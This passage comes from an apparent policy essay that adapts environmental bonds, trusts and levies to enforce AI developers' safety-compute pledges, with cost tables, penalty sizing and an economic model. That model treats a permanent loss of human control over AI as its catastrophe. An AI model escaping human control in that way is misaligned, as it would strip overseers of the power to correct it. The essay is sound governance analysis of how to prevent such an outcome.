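Small developers have a better complaint, because a $1 billion deposit that a large developer could easily afford would shut out a start-up with $200 million. Shogren and colleagues list shortage of cash among the main limits of bonds. Boyd answers a similar complaint from small polluters by pointing out that they are the companies most likely to leave others to pay their costs. That answer applies to AI only if the start-up is building something comparably dangerous.

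Someone also has to check that the security is real. Boyd cites an EPA finding that 19 per cent of the hazardous-waste facilities studied were breaking the rules on financial assurance. One company, Ekco Housewares, filed an insurance policy that it knew was unacceptable and backdated it to hide years without cover. A court fined the company $4.6 million, and an appeals court reduced the fine only slightly.

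### Custody outside the company

Reactor owners cannot make important changes to their trusts if the NRC objects. OpenAI, by contrast, could refuse its safety team's requests for compute because the compute stayed in the company's budget. An AI developer could pay money into a similar trust or assign part of its contract with a cloud provider to an independent research organisation.

Money is easier to hold in reserve than compute. An unused hour on a chip is lost for good, and a chip that sits idle for five years will be out of date, so researchers have to use compute as it arrives. A custodian can hold money until researchers need it and keep it out of the developer's reach if managers change their minds, which makes custody one of the best protections against a broken promise.

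But a trust's money does not guarantee researchers access to the AI models that worry them most. Any qualified contractor can dismantle a reactor, but even a trust with $1 billion to spend on researchers and chips could not study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. The agreement should therefore give the researchers a right of access from the start, while the developer still wants the credit for signing it.

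A developer could also pay $500 million a year into a trust and cut its own safety budget by the same amount. To prevent this, it would have to promise a minimum internal safety budget as well, and someone would have to measure what it spent.

### An outside estimate, revised on a schedule

Companies tend to underestimate their own obligations. Boyd cites an EPA study of 100 facilities that had estimated the cost of closing their landfills; 89 had underestimated it, by about $450 million in total. Revising estimates regularly helps, but they may still be too low. At Zortman-Landusky, the bond rate rose from $750 an acre to $37,000 between 1982 and 1998, when Pegasus failed, and the total was still too small.

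An AI developer has the same reason to guess low, and outsiders have less evidence to correct the guess. An engineer can estimate the cost of removing a million tons of rock, but nobody knows how many chip-years it would take to make a much more capable AI system safe, or whether any number would be enough. An outside body could measure a developer's effort so far, but it could not yet credibly estimate the total needed.

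Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, suggests a way to set a bond for an unprecedented activity. For the familiar parts of the activity, the regulator uses the average loss that past experience suggests. For the new parts, it looks for a very bad outcome that would cause little surprise if it happened. Perrings explains that after Chernobyl, many people would have been little surprised by another nuclear meltdown, even if the accident did not change the probability of one. The regulator then revises the bond as knowledge improves.

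A company has a reason to pay for research if the results could persuade the regulator to reduce its bond. For AI, this incentive is more useful than a long argument over the price of safety. A $10 billion bond with a 2 per cent fee costs $200 million a year. If a $300 million research programme persuades the regulator to reduce the bond to $4 billion, the company saves $120 million a year and recovers the programme's cost in two and a half years.

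However, a developer gains from research that makes its system look safer and loses from research that uncovers a new danger, so it would tend to avoid the questions that most need asking. Perrings would use the interest on the bonds to pay for public research, which could address some of those questions.

Courts may also object to revisions that rest on little evidence. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected the Forest Service's attempt to raise one mine's bond, citing evidence that environmental problems there had not become more serious. An increase based on what a regulator would find surprising could be even harder to defend. A promise to devote a fixed share of compute to safety, reviewed every two years, would be cruder than Perrings's bond but easier to enforce.

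### Payments that grow with compute

West Virginia's coal tax is losing revenue because the mines it depends on are closing. AI developers' use of compute has been growing quickly, so a charge on each unit of it would bring in more as their systems became more capable.

In the earlier example, a developer starts with 100,000 chips and doubles the number every year. If it gave 5 per cent of its compute to safety, it would provide 5,000 chip-years in the first year, 40,000 in the fourth, and 75,000 over the four years. A fixed pledge of 20 per cent of the original chips would provide 80,000 over the same period. But it would provide only 20,000 in the fourth year, when the systems were most powerful, half as much as the 5 per cent pledge.

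Regular payments also limit how much a developer can withhold. If a contribution is due every quarter, outsiders can identify a default within months, instead of waiting up to four years as with OpenAI's pledge.

Training compute is harder to measure than the weight of coal. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise two questions as objections to laws that apply only above a threshold of training compute. The first is whether a model's total should include the compute used to generate its training data. The second is whether the total should count the same work twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

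Such disagreements would matter less under a levy than under a threshold. If two auditors differ by 5 per cent, the payment changes by 5 per cent, whereas near a threshold the same difference can decide whether the law applies. A levy on all compute, including compute used to serve customers, would also remove the need to define training. But a developer that built an equally dangerous system with half the compute would pay half as much. Spending on research and development might be a steadier basis for the levy, although companies could try to label some of it as something else.

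### Release only on verified work

The Nuclear Waste Fund collected fees whether or not the government built a repository. An AI safety fund would need to tie payments to the work they are meant to fund, and this is the hardest feature to carry over.

AI safety research is much harder to judge than mine reclamation. Mine inspectors can see whether a company has filled its pit and whether the grass is growing, though Boyd cites a 1987 GAO report that found the Forest Service's reclamation standards "generally subjective and difficult to measure". In safety research, a failed experiment may be valuable, and the results of a successful one may barely apply to the next model.

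A trustee could check how many chip-hours researchers used, who worked on the project and whether they published the results, including the failures, but it could not verify that an AI system had become safe. For now, the trustee should therefore release funds based on the work done, with specialists from outside the company deciding whether a project counts as safety research. The developer could still fill the programme with easy projects, so the specialists would need the power to reject them.

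The terms should also place the burden of proof on the developer. Boyd points out that a regulator can draw on some letters of credit almost immediately, and the company then has to show that it owed nothing. OpenAI's critics, by contrast, had to prove from outside the company that it had not kept its promise.

*Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* (Smith, 2022) describes a bond that a company forfeits if its activities lead to a specified bad outcome within a set time, whether or not the company was at fault. This would avoid the nearly impossible task of proving that one neglected experiment caused an AI accident. But a developer that did no safety work and was lucky would get all its money back, so such a bond could only supplement one that is returned only if the developer does the work.

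Shogren and colleagues examine the risk that a regulator might keep a bond even when the company has done the work. Boyd finds little evidence that this happens with environmental bonds, partly because courts can apply clear standards. For example, Pennsylvania refused to return a coal company's bond because of polluted water nearby, but a tribunal overruled the state because it had not shown that the water came from the mine. Without a clear definition of safety work, AI developers would have less protection from a hostile regulator, and the public less from a lenient one.

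### Priority over other claimants

In Redwater, the company's assets had to go towards clean-up before the bank could be repaid. A similar rule could reserve some of a bankrupt AI developer's assets for safety. The first need would probably be to protect its models from theft, much as Eagle needed care and maintenance before anybody could restore the site. Money already in a trust would be more useful for this than a priority claim in bankruptcy, because it would be available immediately.

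According to Boyd, American courts have generally let governments enforce orders to post environmental security even after a company files for bankruptcy, because they treat such orders as regulation rather than debt collection. Courts might allow a similar order against a bankrupt AI developer for the same reason, though a developer without cash could not comply.

Priority among creditors doesn't help safety researchers while the developer is solvent, because they are competing with the developer's own product teams. They would need the right to use chips before those teams do, up to the promised share, a right OpenAI's team did not have. But managers can suspend an internal rule when a deadline approaches, so this right would do little without an outside check and a penalty.

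### Laws that could carry the duty

A bond has to secure a definite duty, and few AI laws impose a suitable one. A legislature would have to decide which developers owe safety work, how much they owe and who can enforce the duty.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply AI rules to whole companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount each year on compute or AI research. They estimate that five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems. This suits a promise about safety effort, because the company makes the promise and allocates the compute. A company-wide rule would also be harder to evade than a bond for each large model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed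 many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

California's SB 53, in force from January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these three laws sets a minimum for safety spending or requires developers to post a bond or fund a trust.

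SB 53 could still give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a developer wrote into its framework that 10 per cent of its research compute would go to safety, it would have a duty to comply. But it could lower the figure by publishing a new framework and explaining the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter to a developer that could earn $1.6 billion from the compute.

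European fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with turnover of $50 billion. A fine of that size would matter even to a rich developer, but it would be hard to show that a general duty to reduce risk required a particular amount of compute.

An audit law such as Illinois's could help with measurement if it required auditors to compare a developer's safety effort with a stated figure. Legislators could also borrow from the NRC's rules for reactor trusts by requiring a developer to give notice before reducing a published commitment, and blocking the reduction if the regulator objected. Some developers would respond by promising less or nothing, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

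## Limits of the comparison, and how an AI safety bond might be sized

A legal minimum for safety work must be a specific amount, but nobody can estimate the cost of "enough" AI safety research the way mining regulators estimate the cost of a reclamation plan. AI differs from mining in three other ways: money may not buy the promised compute or researchers when they are needed, safety work can make AI systems more capable, and a developer that keeps its commitment can fall behind a rival that made none.

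### No price for enough safety research

Suggested shares for safety vary. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests at least 25 per cent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

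A legislator can still choose between shares without knowing how much research would be enough. They may only need to know whether 15 per cent would reduce the danger much more than 5 per cent, and how much more it would cost. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model to make such comparisons.

### Gan's model of safety compute

The model follows one developer from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, with 50 per cent going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers.

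The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If it has not happened yet, the risk of it happening in a given month is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the risk of running AI at its current capability for a month, *k* is the risk from each further gain in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard from then on. Slower progress exposes the developer to *h* for longer but gives safety researchers more time to build up *S*.

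More safety compute brings diminishing returns. Half of the original learning continues without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator chooses the split that makes a catastrophe least likely, within limits on delay and on customers' losses. In Gan's main comparison, the limit on customers' losses is 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The table shows the results under this limit when all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

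| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8 per cent throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8 per cent at first, then 5 per cent | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5 per cent | 51.0% |

The last three rows have the same cost to customers, so the differences between them come only from timing. Early safety work removes more hazard because it reduces all the hazard that follows. Suppose a developer faces a total hazard of 1, with three quarters of it in the second half of capability development. Research that halves all later hazard removes 0.5 if it is ready at the start, but only 0.375 if it is ready halfway through. A given share of compute also costs customers less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

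This result could reverse if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. In Gan's baseline, the productivity of a month of safety work would have to more than triple over the period before it could make sense to shift safety compute later relative to customers' use. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher before using most of its promised compute, so its plan needed at least that large a gain under these assumptions. The model also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, regardless of the total. If learning also grows with the total, one reason for starting early disappears.

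Gan then asks what happens if the regulator must choose a fixed split before anyone knows how safety research works. He tries 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, choosing in advance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with the best fixed split chosen with full knowledge. This supports committing to a share now. When safety work does advance capability, choosing in advance can add up to 5.9 points, because the regulator could have afforded more safety work than it chose.

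A split can be close to the best available and still leave the public in great danger. In one version of the model, where the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model helps compare shares but cannot show that any of them is enough.

The model's results also depend on an initial risk of 75 per cent, which comes from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that strict regulation, which he treated as a 12-month pause, could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead, the best customer-funded rule reduces it to about 14 per cent. The model also assumes that somebody can observe and enforce the split.

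The evidence does not settle which use of compute should be cut to make room for safety work. Under Gan's main assumptions, it is better to cut capability research once research uses more than 64 per cent of the total. He calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This points to cutting capability research, but the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

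### Safety work that also advances capability

A technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, whereas refilling an old pit does not help a mining company dig the next one. A developer can also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, and its accounts may be little help in detecting this. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of the share used for safety relied on best-effort labels.

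The AI Futures Project suggests a way to avoid much of the argument over labels. Developers would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. Auditors would mainly check that the developer had published the results and most of the code from its safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

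The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if developers spent it all on capability. It would raise the minimum once the publication rules were working. Developers could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and could ask auditors for further exceptions. They could also meet the requirement by donating compute to independent safety organisations.

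A developer that must publish its experiments may keep its newest code and methods out of them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems where it matters most. As an alternative to mandatory publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors judge what counts as safety research, estimate how much it helps the developer's other work and adjust the minimum accordingly.

The group projects that safety research using 25 per cent of compute would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent used directly for capability research, effectively doubling the 5 per cent the rule allows. If an auditor therefore gave no credit for a fifth of the safety compute, a developer would have to set aside 31.25 per cent of its compute for safety to be credited with 25 per cent.

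A developer could also hide capability work in the customer share by selling computing time to another company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 would set the share at 25 per cent once AI reaches a capability threshold. A threshold spares developers whose systems pose little danger, but it can waste the early months, which matter most in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the later months because it thinks smarter AI systems can help with safety research. It criticises constant compute shares, including its own, for gaining most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Gan's baseline assumes that safety research does not become more productive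 in this way, which explains much of the disagreement.

### When money cannot buy compute or researchers

A reclamation fund can usually hire a contractor when it needs one, but an AI safety fund might find that other buyers have already taken the chips. Gan reports that Anthropic obtains most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance, and that demand has historically exceeded the compute it has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger computing projects take longer to go from initial decision to finished product.

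However, a trust would not have to buy its compute from the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A well-funded trust could outbid some of the other users, although this will get harder if the leading developers keep increasing their share.

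Skilled researchers may be harder to find than chips. They take years to train, and many of those who best understand a developer's newest systems probably work for that developer. A trust can spend some of its money early, for example on fellowships and university posts, so that more researchers are available when the main promise falls due. It also needs to pay salaries that compete with the developer's.

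### Sizing a fund for a 25 per cent promise

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research compute and promises that, in two years, a quarter of this spending will go to safety. At today's rate the promise would cost $5 billion a year, so a $5 billion trust would seem to cover the first year in full. But if spending grows at a yearly rate *g*, the first year of the promise will cost, in billions of dollars,

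cost = 0.25 × 20 × (1 + *g*)^2.

If spending doubles every year, it reaches $80 billion and the promise costs $20 billion. The table compares a fixed $5 billion deposit with an indexed trust, which the developer tops up every three months so that it always holds 25% of current annual spending. The table excludes investment returns.

| Yearly growth in spending | Cost of the promise ($bn) | Covered by a fixed $5bn | Held by the indexed trust three months before the due date ($bn) |
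|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 50 per cent | 11.3 | 44% | 10.2 |
| 100 per cent | 20.0 | 25% | 16.8 |
| 200 per cent | 45.0 | 11% | 34.2 |

A fixed sum is the simplest arrangement, and the developer cannot withhold money it has already handed over. But the sum covers the whole promise only if spending stays flat, which is probably when the extra safety work matters least. A deposit of $20 billion would cover spending that doubles every year, but would take a whole year's research compute budget at the start.

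The indexed trust keeps up much better, as long as the developer keeps paying. If spending doubles annually and the developer stops paying after the first year, the trust has $10 billion, half the required amount. The developer could also reduce its payments by moving research into another company or calling it product development. An auditor would therefore have to check total research spending as well as the payments.

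The developer could instead reserve compute by assigning part of its orders to an outside safety organisation. Suppose it has already ordered $60 billion of the $80 billion of compute it will use in two years. Assigning a quarter of those orders would give the organisation $15 billion of compute, or about 19 per cent of the $80 billion.

Reserved compute protects researchers against rising prices. If compute becomes 50 per cent more expensive, a $20 billion trust can buy only what $13.3 billion would have bought before, while the reserved chips still arrive at the agreed price. If prices halve, the trust can buy twice as much, and the reserved chips cost more than the market price. The reserved chips may also turn out to be poorly suited to safety research. Gan notes that Anthropic has warned of the same risk for its own infrastructure.

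A combination seems best. In this example, the developer could assign the $15 billion of compute on order and build up another $5 billion in an indexed trust. The cash could pay for researchers' salaries and any compute the reserved chips cannot provide.

### Sizing the penalty

A penalty bond deters a developer from breaking its promise only if

chance of forfeiture × size of the bond > gain from breaking the promise.

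In the earlier example, the developer gains $1.60 per dollar withheld and the chance of collecting the bond is 80 per cent, so the bond must exceed twice the amount the developer could still withhold.

If the developer has set aside none of the $20 billion it promised, the bond must exceed $40 billion. An indexed trust reduces the required bond, because the developer cannot take back what it has already paid. With $5 billion in the trust at the start, the developer can withhold $15 billion, so the bond must exceed $30 billion. The required bond falls to $20 billion after a year and to about $6.4 billion three months before the due date. At a fee of 2 per cent, a $30 billion bond would cost $600 million a year, if any group of sureties could provide one.

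The hardest part of this calculation is estimating the gain from breaking the promise, which could rise sharply after the parties have fixed the bond. If the developer is close to a major breakthrough, each dollar it withholds might be worth $5 to it. The bond would then have to exceed $93.75 billion to protect $15 billion of unpaid contributions.

The developer might also be unable to pay a penalty of that size. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, raises the same judgment-proof problem for damages after an AI catastrophe. Penalties are therefore least reliable when a developer is most tempted to break its promise. Money or compute that an outside custodian already controls does not have this weakness.

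### A rival that has posted nothing

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much time a cautious developer might lose. In the model, a developer that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of its compute finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the slower developer has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

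A leading American developer that delays by four months may stay ahead of some rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. But an American competitor two months behind could take the lead during a four-month delay.

A law that imposed the same share on every American developer would remove most of this problem at home. The AI Futures Project argues that it would also slow Chinese developers, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. If China sped up anyway, the United States could relax its rules. A safety contract could let an outside body reduce the share from, say, 25 to 15 per cent if a foreign rival came too close. This would preserve some safety work when competition was fiercest, whereas Anthropic's revised policy removed its promise to pause in that situation.

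The developer could also take the safety compute from the compute that serves its customers. In Gan's model this does not delay capability research, so a rival gains no time. The rival may gain customers, though, and a developer with less revenue may be able to buy fewer chips later. Gan's model leaves out the effect on chip purchases because the developer's total compute grows at the same rate whatever it earns.

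### Paying for harm or for prevention

Bonds for safety effort pay for research before anything goes wrong. Several other proposals would compensate victims of an AI accident and encourage prevention only indirectly, by making accidents or unsafe practices more expensive for developers.

With an AI risk bond, investors put money into escrow and the developer pays them interest. If the AI system causes a harmful event described in the bond's terms, some or all of the money compensates the victims. Otherwise the investors get their money back. The developer chooses which events count, but investors can demand more interest if the terms are vague or the system seems dangerous. This design deals with the failures of today's AI systems, such as confident false statements that damage someone's reputation.

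AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar instrument for larger disasters, based on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company would hold the investors' money. A court ruling, a measurable event or the industry's combined losses could trigger a payout. Each developer's payments to investors would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices.

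AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top for taking such an uncertain risk, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, though AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to several billion dollars within years.

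At the initial size, the bond would give developers only a weak incentive for safety. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if better practices reduced its rate from 14 to 10 per cent. That might pay for a few more audits, but it would hardly influence a decision about $20 billion of compute. The price could still be a useful warning, since investors' refusal to buy the bonds at plausible rates might mean they saw more danger than the developers admitted.

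Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness. The idea comes from the state associations that protect customers when an insurer fails. Unlike West Virginia's coal fund, the proposal would not collect money in advance.

As in a pooled fund, developers would have a reason to watch each other, and they might also share safety tools. But they might take more risks if others would help pay, so Friedman suggests that the others pay only after the responsible company has spent all its own money. He would consider exceptions, because a failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough or might sell its technology to a less careful owner.

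The industry might still be unable to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI disaster on that scale would probably reduce the value of every AI developer at once. West Virginia's fund faced a smaller version of this problem when many coal companies got into financial trouble at the same time.

One practical advantage of compensation over a required share of compute is that nobody has to define safety research, so developers can choose whatever reduces accidents most cheaply. But developers still couldn't pay in full for the largest disasters (the judgment-proof problem), and no payment could make up for human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

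Liability rules could also discourage safety research if legislators design them badly. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness partly from its compute. Under such a formula, a developer that bought $20 billion of extra compute for safety research would be rated riskier and owe a larger share of other companies' damages, unless the formula excluded compute that an auditor had verified was used for safety research.
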